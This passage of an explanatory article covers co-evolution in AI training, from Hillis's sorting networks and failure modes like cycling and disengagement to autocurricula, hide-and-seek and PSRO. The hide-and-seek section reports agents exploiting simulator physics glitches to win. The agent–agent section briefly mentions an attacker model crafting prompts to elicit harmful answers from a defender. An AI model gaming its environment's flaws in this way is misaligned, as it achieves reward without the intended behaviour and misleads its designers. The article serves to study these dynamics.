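# Co-evolution in AI systems and how designers can steer it toward intelligent behaviour

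## What does it mean for agents and their training to evolve together?

In artificial intelligence, co-evolution is a process in which two or more adapting parts keep changing the pressures on each other. One part is usually a system that attempts problems. The other may be an opponent, a source of new problems, a judge of the answers, or the rule by which the system learns. The word comes from biology, where a host and its parasite can each drive changes in the other. Hillis (1990) had an early success with the idea in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, breeding sorting procedures against a population of evolving test cases. Researchers now apply the idea to large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, because training can get harder as the learner improves without a person writing every new exercise.

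### Learning by reward and by selection

An agent is a system that observes, acts, and changes under training or selection. Its environment is everything outside the agent that it acts on and receives feedback from, including its tasks. For a program that repairs software, the environment includes the faulty code, the bug reports, and the tests the repaired code must pass.

Reinforcement learning is one common way to train an agent. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as a loop over time steps. At step t, the agent receives a representation of the environment's current state, s(t), and picks an action, a(t), available in that state. One step later, it receives a numerical reward, r(t+1), and enters a new state, s(t+1). The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a reinforcement-learning method specifies how experience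 changes the policy, and that the aim is roughly to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. An agent may therefore do well to accept a poor reward now if the action leads to better states later.

Evolutionary search works on a population of candidate solutions. The computer scores each candidate with a fitness function and discards many of the low scorers. It then builds a new population from the survivors by mutation, which makes small random changes, and recombination, which joins pieces of two parents. Over many rounds, the population's fitness generally rises, even if no candidate learns anything during its existence.

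Both methods depend on a training signal, which is the reward, score or judgement that determines how an agent changes or which agents survive. Designers usually set the tasks and the signal in advance and don't change them afterwards. Ray (1996), in *Coevolution*, observed that a traditional fitness function evaluates each candidate in isolation from the rest of the population. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that research on language-model agents typically treats environments as "fixed and passive systems".

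Fixed tasks have the advantage that a score of 70 means the same thing this month as it did last month. But they can stop being useful over time. An exam doesn't distinguish between students if they all get full marks or all get zero. If an examiner uses the results to write new questions about the students' weak points, the students' progress changes the exam, and the exam changes what they study next. Training of this kind changes both the agent and its tasks.

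### A formal definition

Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, a survey published in August 2026, turn this picture into a definition. A system S consists of a group of agents A and an environment E. Each agent has a model (the trained network) and may have a harness, which is the memory, tools, prompts and workflows around the model. The group also has a structure: who plays which role, and who communicates with whom. An update mechanism, Ω, carries the system from one step to the next, using τ, the record of what the agents did and observed:

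S(t+1) = Ω(S(t), τ(t))

Ω is broader than a learning algorithm. It specifies what may change, when it changes, how new variants arise, where the process runs, and how to judge the result. Co-evolution also requires the system to have two distinct parts, x and y, that both change from one step to the next and put evolutionary pressure on each other. If only x changes, the process is ordinary training. Two agents that train side by side on unrelated tasks are not co-evolving either, because neither affects the other.

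The definition doesn't include a way to measure "pressure", but a practical check is to freeze one part and see whether the other develops differently. Zong and colleagues collected published comparisons between freezing one part and letting it evolve, with the same underlying model and evaluation in both cases. They found that letting it evolve improved performance in most settings.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of co-evolution. In asynchronous co-evolution, the agent and environment take turns changing, and each update guides the next one on the other side. In synchronous co-evolution, both change within a single training cycle.

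Zong and colleagues sort the field into three stages, according to how much of the system is free to change.

In agent–agent co-evolution, the agents adapt to one another while the environment stays fixed. For example, an attacking model may write prompts to elicit harmful answers from a defending model. As the defender learns to refuse them, the attacker has to find new ones. Agents can also cooperate, as when partners with a shared goal adjust to each other's growing skill.

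In agent–environment co-evolution, the tasks, the feedback or the world in which the agents act can change along with the agents. The survey includes programs that write problems near the limit of a learner's ability, even if the program is itself an agent, because it does not compete or collaborate with the learner inside the same task.

In meta co-evolution, the update mechanism Ω can itself change. The co-evolving system must prompt the revision of Ω, and the revised Ω must then alter how that system develops. Few works meet this standard, since most candidates let one agent rewrite its own learning procedure without a co-evolving system. The survey credits one work, RQGM, with going further. Its task-solving agents and their evaluators evolve together, and a higher-level agent uses feedback from both to guide later changes.

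Meta co-evolution is of interest because gains in the other two stages tend to shrink as training goes on. The evidence for this is fairly rough, since the survey's curves show each result as a fraction of the best improvement in the same run and omit runs that never improved. Zong and colleagues hope that a changeable mechanism would lead toward open-endedness, the continued production of new and learnable things, though they say co-evolution does not guarantee it.

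### What does not qualify

A fixed curriculum does not meet the definition. If a designer arranges a thousand problems from easy to hard and gives them to a learner in that order, nothing the learner does affects which problem comes next. If the program instead picks each problem based on the learner's recent results, Zong and colleagues count it as agent–environment co-evolution, even when the pool of problems never grows. This reading is generous, because the only part of the environment that adapts may be a set of sampling weights.

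Two language models co-evolve only when their interaction leaves lasting changes in both and those changes go on shaping each other. If they debate, negotiate or divide up a job but finish with the same weights, memories and instructions they had at the start, they have not co-evolved. An agent that keeps improving against unchanging tasks and feedback is an example of self-evolution, even if its model and its harness both change, because the survey treats the pair as one agent.

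Self-play, in which a model's opponents, partners or problem-setters are copies or versions of itself, is harder to classify. Zong and colleagues don't count it as co-evolution when only the current learner changes, such as when a program practises against stored copies of its past self. Yet their agent–agent category includes systems in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The distinction seems to be whether both roles keep adapting, but when the roles share weights, the answer depends partly on how the system is described.

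### Hillis's sorting networks

Hillis's experiment used sorting networks. A sorting network is a list of steps for putting numbers in order. Each step compares the numbers in two specified positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The list stays the same whatever the numbers are, and a good network has as few steps as possible.

Dobbelaere's *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs* lists a network that sorts four numbers with five compare-and-exchange steps. With the positions numbered 0 to 3, the network compares 0 with 2, 1 with 3, 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and finally 1 with 2, each time putting the smaller number in the lower position. Without the last step, it still sorts 4, 3, 2, 1 correctly but leaves 1, 3, 2, 4 unchanged.

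A network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort anything, so a complete test needs only those sequences. For four positions there are 16, and the damaged network fails on just two, 0101 and 1010. Ten sequences drawn at random, with repeats allowed, would miss the fault about one time in four.

Hillis worked on networks that sort sixteen numbers, where a complete test takes 2^16, or 65,536, sequences. In 1962 Bose and Nelson gave a method that needed 65 exchanges and conjectured that nobody could do better. Others got to 63 in 1964. Shapiro reached 62 in 1969, and Green reached 60 later that year. Green's figure is still the record in the table kept by Dobbelaere, which gives 57 as the proven lower bound. The minimum was still unknown in August 2026, when *Optimal sorting networks* recorded proofs of minimum size only for networks of up to 12 inputs.

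The first version of the experiment had no parasites. Each individual was a network of between 60 and 120 exchanges. Hillis set the minimum at 60, the size of the best known network, so the search could match the record but not beat it. He also gave the search a head start. Most of the known short networks begin with the same 32 exchanges, so he put those into every member of the starting population and made the rest random.

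The computer scored each network by the share of a random sample of test cases that it sorted correctly, and the better half of the population bred. The 65,536 networks sat on a two-dimensional grid whose opposite edges joined, and they mated with near neighbours. After runs of up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 exchanges, no better than Bose and Nelson managed in 1962.

Hillis saw two problems. The population was getting stuck on local optima, solutions that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere. A few designs would spread until each dominated its own region of the grid. Crosses between them did not work, and progress usually stopped. The testing was also wasteful. After the first few generations, almost every viable network passed most of the tests, so the scores barely distinguished better networks from worse ones.

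He then added a second population to the same grid, called parasites, each of which was a set of 10 to 20 test cases. In every generation, each network had to sort the test cases of the parasite at its location. The network scored by sorting them correctly, and the parasite scored one point for each case the network got wrong. Each population then went through its own selection, mutation and recombination, and their offspring were paired in the next generation.

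The proposer creates or selects problems, and the solver attempts them. Later researchers use many names for these two roles, including teacher and student, or challenger and solver. Zong and colleagues count test cases as part of the environment, so under their classification this is agent–environment co-evolution.

With parasites, the best network had 61 exchanges, four fewer than without them and one more than Green's.

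Hillis gives two reasons for the gain, one for each of the earlier faults. When many networks share the same imperfect design, parasites that expose its flaw score well and multiply. The networks' scores then fall, and the design becomes less common. He describes "successive waves of epidemic and immunity". Runs with fixed criteria tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with parasites showed no such tendency after tens of thousands.

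The other reason is that each generation takes less computing. Only test sets that reveal weaknesses become common, so a few tests per network are enough. In the four-number example, a parasite carrying 0101 would thrive against the damaged network, while one carrying only 0000, which is already sorted, would score nothing and die out.

These numbers need some caution because both 65 and 61 are best results. Hillis reports that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but not how many runs he made or how much they varied. The runs with parasites also lasted longer, although the others stalled early, which suggests that extra time would not have helped them much. More importantly, Hillis published no figures for the runs in which he varied the test cases over time or across the grid without evolving them. The published results therefore don't show how much of the benefit came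 from the tests adapting rather than just changing.

In *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, Pagie and Mitchell noted that earlier work on co-evolution had both successes and failures. In their own experiments, 86 of 100 co-evolutionary runs produced high-quality solutions.

### The designer's problem

Unlike most designers, Hillis could measure exactly how good any network was. He could take it off the grid, run it on all 65,536 sequences and count its exchanges. The parasites affected the course of the search but didn't change the definition of a correct sort.

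Co-evolution is particularly appealing when there is no definition of a good solution. Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, points out that writing an adequate fitness function can be as hard as solving the problem itself, and that co-evolution removes the need for one by letting individuals score each other through competition. *Coevolutionary Principles*, a handbook chapter, goes further and presents co-evolutionary algorithms as methods for problems that have no available function for evaluating solutions.

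Nobody can write a finite set of tests that guarantees a system will behave intelligently in every other case. Such a set exists for sorting networks, because a network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any input. Benchmarks for intelligent behaviour sample only some abilities. The scores that co-evolving parts give each other are only relative evidence. A solver that handles nine in ten of its proposer's problems may be very capable, or the problems may be poor. Relative scores also allow cycling, where each version beats the last but nothing improves overall, and disengagement, where one side wins so completely that the scores no longer show which individuals are better.

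The designer still has some influence. Hillis did not know what the finished network would look like, but he chose the 32 seeded exchanges, the floor of 60 and the rule that neighbours mate, and all three affected which networks could appear. Making such choices is a form of steering, which means influencing the direction of a process without specifying its end product. Designers can still steer in this way when there is no exact test to aim at.

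## Why do co-evolving systems stall or go in circles, and how can one tell?

When the only measure of co-evolving parts is how they score against each other, their scores can hide progress or falsely suggest it. If everyone in a chess club improves at the same rate, their win rates will stay the same. One member's win rate can also rise just because the others have stopped practising.

A score against current rivals measures relative fitness. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call graphs of relative fitness over time "effectively meaningless", because each point is measured against different opponents. Even rankings are unreliable, because a change in the opposing population can reverse the order of two individuals (*Governing Strategic Dynamics*, 2025).

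Miconi and Channon distinguish three kinds of progress in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*. Local progress means newer individuals do better than their immediate predecessors against current opponents. Historical progress means they do better against past opponents. Global progress means they do better against all possible opponents. Designers usually want global progress, but selection rewards only local progress.

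### Disengagement and the "greater than" game

*Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) presented simple number games for studying how co-evolution fails. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) used a version of one of them, the "greater than" game. Each individual is a string of 100 bits, and its value is the number of ones. When two individuals meet, the one with more ones scores 1 and the other scores 0, or each scores a half if they draw. The scores show only who beat whom, so they don't measure how close a string is to the best possible value of 100.

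Two populations, solvers and proposers, each contain 25 bit strings that start as all zeros. In each generation, every string plays five members of the other population. The computer picks each parent by drawing two strings and keeping the one with the higher score. It then copies the parent, giving each bit a 0.005 chance of being replaced by a random value, which is a one with probability β, the mutation bias. A population with a higher β has an easier game, much as attacking may be easier than defending in a real problem.

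Without selection, the number of ones in a string, k, changes by an average of 0.005 × (100β − k) per generation, so it drifts towards 100β, which is 50 when β is 0.5.

With β at 0.5 for both populations, both reached 100 ones. Selection was strong enough to overcome mutation, which at 100 ones removes an average of 0.25 ones from each copy. Each match divides one point between the two sides, so the average score stays at about 0.5 while both populations improve from the worst possible string to the best.

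Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge then gave the proposers a bias of 0.75 and the solvers 0.25. Both populations climbed to about 50 ones by generation 150. At 50 ones, mutation adds an eighth of a one per generation to the average proposer and removes an eighth from the average solver. Before long, every proposer had more ones than every solver, so all the proposers scored 1 and all the solvers scored 0. With scores tied within each population, the choice between two parents became random. The proposers drifted to 75 ones and the solvers fell back to 25.

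This is called disengagement. A solver that gains a few ones still loses every match, so selection can't favour it. The winning side also stalls because it already has a perfect score, even though its strings are 25 ones short of the best possible. The two populations are 50 ones apart, and chance alone won't close the gap.

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge tested a remedy that acts when the gap between the populations' average scores grows. It replaces some of the leading population's best members with its worst, and does the opposite in the trailing population. They tried 50 combinations of bias, with 50 runs each, and the remedy kept the populations engaged in every run for 38 of the combinations. They compared it with an automatic form of reduced virulence, which limits the reward for winning too often. That method kept the populations engaged in every run for 12 combinations, although its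 settings came from shorter runs and a narrower range of biases. Each method found the best string in every run for only 18 combinations, so keeping two populations engaged does not guarantee that either reaches the best solution.

Miconi and Channon instead compare two members of the same population by how well each does against a single opponent. Against a proposer with 75 ones, solvers with 25 and 30 ones both lose, but by margins of 50 and 45, so selection can still favour the better one. They report that this eliminates disengagement in tasks with continuous scores. It doesn't help when the only result is a win or a loss.

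### Overspecialisation and mediocre stable states

Scores can also look healthy while the system goes in a poor direction. Cartlidge describes two co-evolving populations of tennis players, one of which has slow reactions. The other starts hitting the ball harder, and power escalates while agility, accuracy and stamina suffer. Both sides may still win and lose matches, so they have not disengaged, but an all-round player could beat any of them.

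Individuals overspecialise when a task needs several skills but their current opponents test only some of them. One remedy is resource sharing, which splits a fixed reward for beating an opponent among everyone who beats it. An individual then earns more for beating an opponent that few others can beat than for beating one that many can. This keeps a wider range of skills in the population, though each member may still be specialised.

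In a mediocre stable state, the two sides settle into play that neither has a reason to change, although much better play is possible. Suppose two populations of chess strategies take turns playing white, and every strategy deliberately loses when playing black. Each population wins half its games, just as it would if both played well and were evenly matched. Cartlidge compares this to the Western Front in the First World War, where troops on both sides avoided unnecessary killing by firing artillery at the same time each day. Officers ended the arrangement by rotating the troops and ordering raids.

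Mediocre stability can also happen within one population. In a coin-toss game, one population generates heads or tails and the other predicts the result. Ideally, every predictor would guess at random. But if half of them always guess heads and the rest always guess tails, the average success rate is still 50%, even though each predictor would always be wrong against a coin that only lands the other way. In 2004, Cartlidge knew of no technique designed specifically to counter mediocre stability, although his own experiments did so by combining reduced virulence with methods that keep a population diverse.

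### Cycling

Cycling can arise when superiority is intransitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. It can also arise when a population forgets an old skill, because selection doesn't preserve skills that no current opponent tests. An old strategy may then become effective again.

Cartlidge and Bullock produced cycles by co-evolving two populations of 20 rock–paper–scissors players. Each player had three numbers, adding up to 100, that set its probability of choosing each move. In every generation, it played ten bouts against each of its 20 opponents. When one population favoured rock, the other soon evolved to favour paper, which made scissors the best reply. A full cycle took about 40 generations.

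The best strategy is to play each move a third of the time, but selection doesn't keep a population there. Every strategy has the same average score against an opponent that plays all three moves equally often, so the population can drift away from the equal mix without penalty until the other side starts to exploit its bias.

### What a single rating leaves out

Few games are as purely cyclic as rock–paper–scissors. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show how to split any table of results from a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, into a rating part and a cyclic part. Let M(i, j) be the margin by which player i beats player j, so that M(j, i) = −M(i, j). With n players, the rating of player i is its total margin divided by n:

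r(i) = (1/n) × Σⱼ M(i, j)

The ratings alone would give a margin of r(i) − r(j), and the rest of the actual margin is the cyclic part. Any table has only one such split, as *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) explains.

Suppose A beats B by 3, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 1. A's total margin is 3 − 1 = 2, so its rating is 2/3. B's rating is 0 and C's is −2/3.

| Pairing | Actual margin | Margin from the ratings | Cyclic remainder |
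|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 2/3 | 7/3 |
| B against C | 3 | 2/3 | 7/3 |
| C against A | 1 | −4/3 | 7/3 |

A has the highest rating and C the lowest, so by the ratings A should beat C by 4/3, but C wins. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squares add up, and the ratings account for only about 14% of the total squared margin. A designer who keeps A because it has the highest rating and trains a new player to beat it may end up with C, the lowest-rated player.

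The ratings also depend on who else is in the population. With six copies of A and one each of B and C, C's rating rises to 3/8 and A's falls to 1/4. C now ranks first, although no player has changed. This matters in co-evolution because successful individuals leave many copies.

Balduzzi and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied Elo ratings, the system used in chess, to programs that play Go. One version of AlphaGo, using a value network, beat a version using a policy network in 70% of games. The policy-network version beat another program, Zen, every time, but Zen beat the value-network version in 60% of games. The Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Adding two numbers per program to describe the cyclic part of the results gave the right favourite in all three.

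*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) extended the split between a rating part and a cyclic part to games between agents with continuously adjustable parameters, such as neural networks. This split explains why self-play works in some games and not others. If a game has only a rating part, a new agent that beats the latest version also beats every earlier one. If a game is purely cyclic, each gain against one opponent comes with a loss against another, and no agent has a meaningful overall strength.

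The method therefore compares whole populations. Each population uses the best mixture of its members against the other, and the expected result is its score. In the example with A, B and C, the mixture that no player can beat uses A three-sevenths of the time, B one-seventh and C three-sevenths. C is used as often as A even though it has the lowest rating. Adding copies of a player doesn't change a population's score, and adding a new member never lowers it. However, the method can only use players it has seen, so a player that seems to lose to everyone may be part of a cycle that nobody has found yet.

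A cyclic remainder does not prove that there is a cycle. If A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and A beats C by 1, the order is clear, but the formula still leaves a remainder of 1/3 on each pairing because additive ratings would require A to beat C by 2. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games often have a consistent order that additive ratings fail to fit. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) gives a four-player game without cycles in which Elo puts two players in the wrong order. To confirm a cycle, one has to check who beats whom.

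### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy share a shape. Height represents strength, and width represents the number of styles at that strength that beat one another in cycles. The shape is wide in the middle and narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play extremely badly or extremely well, and far more in between.

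"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies at middling levels of skill. Two players can use their early moves as a code, placing stones on their own halves of the board to tell each other which strategy they are following. They can exchange about 1,000 bits this way while either player can still win or resign. Each strategy can then follow a prearranged table that specifies which strategies it beats and which it loses to, and the table can contain any pattern, including one long cycle. Nobody would play these strategies in a real match, but a learning algorithm that only has to beat its current opponents could come across weak strategies like them.

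The narrow top is a hypothesis with experimental support. For each game, Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 players, mostly by varying the settings and random seeds of two search methods, and included some designed to lose. They also used agents from AlphaStar, a program trained to play StarCraft II. All nine real games had the expected shape. Colonel Blotto, which theorists use to study resource allocation, did not, because stronger play required mixing more and more strategies.

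They then tested how many opponents a learner needs. They started with a population of the weakest players and, at each step, replaced its oldest member with the weakest player that could beat the population on average. In the real games, small populations went in circles, but populations above a critical size reached the best player in almost every experiment. A single member was enough in a game with a perfect rating order, while no population size worked in a purely cyclic game.

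This suggests that an agent with a strong start, perhaps from imitating good human players, needs fewer opponents because it begins nearer the narrow top. But designers can't calculate the critical size without searching the whole game. Tasks invented during training also may not have the same shape as games that people chose because they were fun to play.

### How to detect progress

The most direct check is a held-out test, which plays no part in training. Most problems have too many cases for the exhaustive test that Hillis used. Cartlidge describes how researchers measured their co-evolved backgammon players against Pubeval, a fixed program. Such a test is useful only while players of different ability score differently on it, and writing a good one may be as hard as solving the original problem.

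In 1995, Cliff and Miller proposed a way to tell progress from cycling that needs no outside standard. They saved the best individual from each generation and, after the run, matched it against the best opponents from that generation and all earlier ones. They plotted the results as a grid of shaded squares. If progress is steady, each individual beats its ancestors' opponents, the oldest by the most, so the shading changes smoothly. If the system cycles regularly, each individual beats recent opponents but loses to some older ones, which produces diagonal bands.

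Real plots are rarely so clear. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 in the literature. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular "tartan" pattern of lines and rectangles. None had regular bands. Cartlidge and Bullock showed that both irregular cycles and random drift can produce tartan patterns, which some researchers had taken as evidence of cycling. They recommend adding a plot of specific events, such as each generation in which the best player mostly chooses rock. In their simple game, this plot showed the same sequence repeating.

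Dominance plots are a simpler alternative. They mark a generation only when its best individual beats every individual already marked. This filters out noise, but Cartlidge warns that it also discards most of the information.

Matches against ancestors test only historical progress, because all the opponents come from the same run. Cross-play pits agents from separate runs against each other, which tests whether they can handle opponents with a different history. It has also exposed a weakness in one of the main remedies for cycling.

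### Adding memory

*Governing Strategic Dynamics* attributes cycling and several related failures to the lack of a reference that is stable but keeps improving. An archive of past opponents is one way to provide it.

The simplest archive is the hall of fame, which Rosin and Belew introduced in 1997. It stores the best individual from every generation, and new individuals have to play some of these champions as well as their current rivals, so a strategy that beats current rivals but loses to old champions scores poorly. But the archive keeps growing while the current population stays the same size, so current rivals make up less and less of the test. Co-evolution gradually turns into ordinary evolution against a nearly fixed target, which can get stuck in local optima.

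Miconi and Channon call this "ossification" and describe a result from Nolfi and Floreano, who compared runs with and without a hall of fame. Individuals from the hall-of-fame runs were better at beating their own ancestors. But in the more complex settings, individuals from runs without it won more often when the two groups competed. The hall of fame had improved historical progress but somewhat reduced global progress. A later variant by Olsson saves computation by admitting an individual to the hall of fame only if it beats all current and archived opponents.

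Pareto archives keep individuals for their particular strengths. One individual dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. The archive discards dominated individuals and keeps the rest. In the earlier example, A, B and C would all stay, because each does better than the other two against some opponent. This protects unusual skills, but Cartlidge lists drawbacks. Finding the non-dominated set takes many matches, the set can become very large and hardly change, and it isn't clear which member to use as the final answer. Newer versions prune the archive to keep it manageable.

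Spatial separation preserves variety without storing past individuals. Individuals live on a grid and compete only with their neighbours, as in Hillis's experiment, so different regions can hold different strategies. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge report that spatial methods have succeeded where others failed, and that researchers attribute this to the greater diversity of challenges. However, good solutions spread slowly because they can only pass from neighbour to neighbour. Separation alone is also not enough, since Hillis's networks stalled on their grid until he added parasites.

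### Keeping a solution once found

A population can also find the right answer and then lose it. This is easy to miss in a co-evolving system because there is no fixed score for identifying the best individual so far. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, work out when this will happen if the right answer is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where either side would do worse by changing its strategy alone.

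The analysis uses two quantities. γ is a threshold for the share of all possible pairings between the two populations that are at the equilibrium, and q is the probability that mutation leaves both members of a pair unchanged. An algorithm is stable if, starting with a share of at least γ, it is overwhelmingly likely to stay above γ for a time that grows exponentially with population size.

Even if selection picked the equilibrium pair every time, mutation would leave only a fraction q of the copies intact. So if q is less than γ, no selection method is stable on problems with a single solution and long enough bit strings.

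For specific algorithms, the requirement is stricter. One of them draws two pairs and keeps the first if each of its members does at least as well against its partner as its counterpart from the second pair would. Otherwise it keeps the second pair. This algorithm is stable on any game with a single strict equilibrium if

q > 1 / (3√γ − 2γ)²

The condition is easiest to meet when γ is 9/16, where q must be above about 0.79. If mutation flips each bit independently, that allows an average of roughly 0.12 flips per string. A common setting of one flip per string gives a q of only about 0.14. The bound is tight, since on some games the algorithm is unstable whenever q falls below it. Designers face a trade-off because less mutation makes a solution easier to keep but harder to find.

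Benford and Lehre checked their results on three games with populations of 10,000. They placed a chosen share of each population at the equilibrium and ran each setting 25 times. For both algorithms, behaviour changed from stable to unstable between the theoretical limits.

The guarantee doesn't apply when γ is a quarter or less, because the formula then requires q to be at least 1, which would rule out mutation. It therefore doesn't protect an equilibrium that has just appeared in a single pair, although very small shares did survive in some experimental runs. The theory also doesn't cover rock–paper–scissors, where the equal mix is an equilibrium but not a strict one.

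## What can agents learn from adapting opponents and partners?

Co-evolution often stalls or returns to earlier strategies, but when it works, an improving rival gives a learner harder problems that nobody had to write. Agents trained this way have learned to use tools, play a difficult video game at expert level and score higher on mathematics tests, though the skills don't always carry over to other tasks.

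### A curriculum nobody wrote

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes et al., 2019) explains the idea with a one-player version of Go. The player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 board and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once a learner finds this solution, it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

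Learners that adapt to each other generate a series of challenges called an autocurriculum. Autocurricula appeal to researchers because of what Leibo and colleagues call the "problem problem", which is that agents can only become as clever as their environments require, and designing more environments by hand is slow.

An autocurriculum also changes how agents explore. A reinforcement learner usually has to try actions that look worse than the one it currently rates highest, in case one turns out to be better. When the opponent adapts, the highest-rated action stops working, so the learner reaches new situations even if it only pursues reward.

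This doesn't guarantee endless progress, because an autocurriculum can cycle or, in a game with few strategies, settle into an equilibrium. To avoid losing old skills, successful self-play programs usually practise against many older versions of themselves. But some forgetting is harmless. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by self-play, rediscovered several standard human opening patterns and later dropped some for new variations.

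### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders received +1 at each time step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. Neither team was rewarded for touching the objects.

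At first, the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders began pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them to make shelters. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to push a ramp against a shelter and climb in. Within about 10 million more, the hiders learned to take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.

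After around 380 million games, the seekers started bringing a box to a locked ramp, using the ramp to climb onto the box, and riding it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building. OpenAI wrote that it hadn't known the environment supported some of these strategies.

This took a lot of computing. With the standard settings, the agents needed about 132 million games, or 34 hours of training, to reach the fourth stage, in which the hiders lock the ramps away. Runs that used much less experience for each update did not reach that stage within the games allowed. Fewer stages appeared when the worlds varied less from game to game, so competition alone was not enough to produce them all.

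Riding a box works only because the simulator lets agents push themselves along while standing on a box they are holding. Two of the six stages therefore depend on a quirk of the physics. The technology site Packt Hub lists other unplanned behaviour. Some hiders exploited the way objects collide to remove ramps from the play area. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, hiders ran away endlessly with a box, until the designers added a penalty for leaving the area.

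Baker and colleagues tested whether the hide-and-seek agents had learned anything more general by giving them five new tasks, including counting objects, locking boxes in a set order and building from a blueprint. They compared the results with those of agents trained from scratch and agents previously rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three of the five tasks.

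OpenAI acknowledged that the earlier training did not greatly improve performance or learning speed. The agents could position boxes precisely to build a shelter during the game, but a little practice wasn't enough for them to reuse that skill elsewhere. OpenAI suspected that the networks had stored their skills in a tangled form that was hard to adapt. Competition still produced more purposeful behaviour than rewarding novelty, which mostly led agents to move objects around without an obvious aim.

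### Trying more strategies

The hide-and-seek teams mostly switched methods instead of getting steadily better at one, although their competition resembled an arms race. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (Wagner, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) studied the difference between switching methods and steadily improving one, using digital predators and prey.

Wagner and colleagues used Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves with random mutations and compete for food. Programs that gather enough food reproduce, with no fitness function to rank them. Predators get their food by catching prey. Both predators and prey can evolve to use sensors that detect what is in front of them. The researchers ran 30 populations with predators and 30 without, each for about 19,500 prey generations.

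Prey that evolved with predators based 9.4% of their actions on sensory information, compared with 5.0% for prey that evolved without them. Adding walls and obstacles to the world made no detectable difference. Populations with predators also tried a wider range of behaviour. When the researchers plotted how often each population moved and turned, those with predators travelled a median distance of 11,222 steps across the plot over their history, compared with 6,399 for those without.

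To measure progress, the researchers released predators from the middle of each run among prey from different times. These predators caught the latest prey about a third less often than the earliest. The prey kept getting harder to catch even during periods when their use of sensory information hardly changed, and they weren't fleeing over longer and longer distances either. Wagner and colleagues call this a "strategy chase", in which prey move between behaviours of similar complexity because predators haven't yet adapted to the new behaviour.

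The prey also became better at finding food. When the researchers made food invisible to the prey, the fitness of those that had evolved with predators fell by 9.8%, while those that had evolved without predators were barely affected. Each population that had evolved with predators also competed against 30 that had not, with no predators present. Its descendants were in the majority at the end of a median of 23.5 of the 30 contests. The prey seem to have reused parts of their escape behaviour for foraging, which is a clearer case of transfer than anything in hide-and-seek.

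The experiment doesn't show that exploration caused all of these benefits. Predators increased both exploration and the use of sensory information, and the researchers did not vary the two separately. They also compared evolving predators with none, so a fixed set of predators might have produced some of the same benefits.

### Choosing opponents from a population

If variety helps, designers need a way to decide which opponents a learner should meet. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a general method called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. It builds up a population one policy at a time:

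1. Each player starts with a single policy that acts at random.
2. The computer plays the policies against each other and records the average results in a table.
3. A solver uses the table to choose a mixture of policies for each player, such as an equilibrium mixture.
4. Each player trains a new policy against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture. These opponents stay fixed during training, so any ordinary reinforcement-learning method will work.
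5. The new policies join the population, and the process returns to step 2.

Suppose PSRO starts with a population that plays only rock in rock–paper–scissors. The best response is paper, so PSRO adds it. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium between these two policies is to always play paper, and the next policy added is scissors. With all three policies, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, which no new policy can beat. A learner that trained only against the latest policy would instead return to rock and repeat the cycle. But PSRO has to find every strategy in this game before it can stop, and Lanctot and colleagues note that this can happen in larger games too.

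A mixture that puts all its weight on the newest opponent gives an older method called iterated best response, while one that weights all past opponents equally gives fictitious play. An equilibrium mixture may leave out poor strategies completely, and a new policy then never learns to deal with them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave each policy in the population a minimum probability. With ten policies and their exploration setting at 0.4, that minimum is 4%.

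In tests on Leduc poker, a game with six cards, PSRO and a faster parallel version approached equilibrium more quickly at first than a rival method, neural fictitious self-play, which eventually got closer. The PSRO players won more against fixed, weaker opponents. A designer may therefore prefer neural fictitious self-play for a player that nobody can exploit, and PSRO for one that exploits its opponents' mistakes.

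### AlphaStar's league

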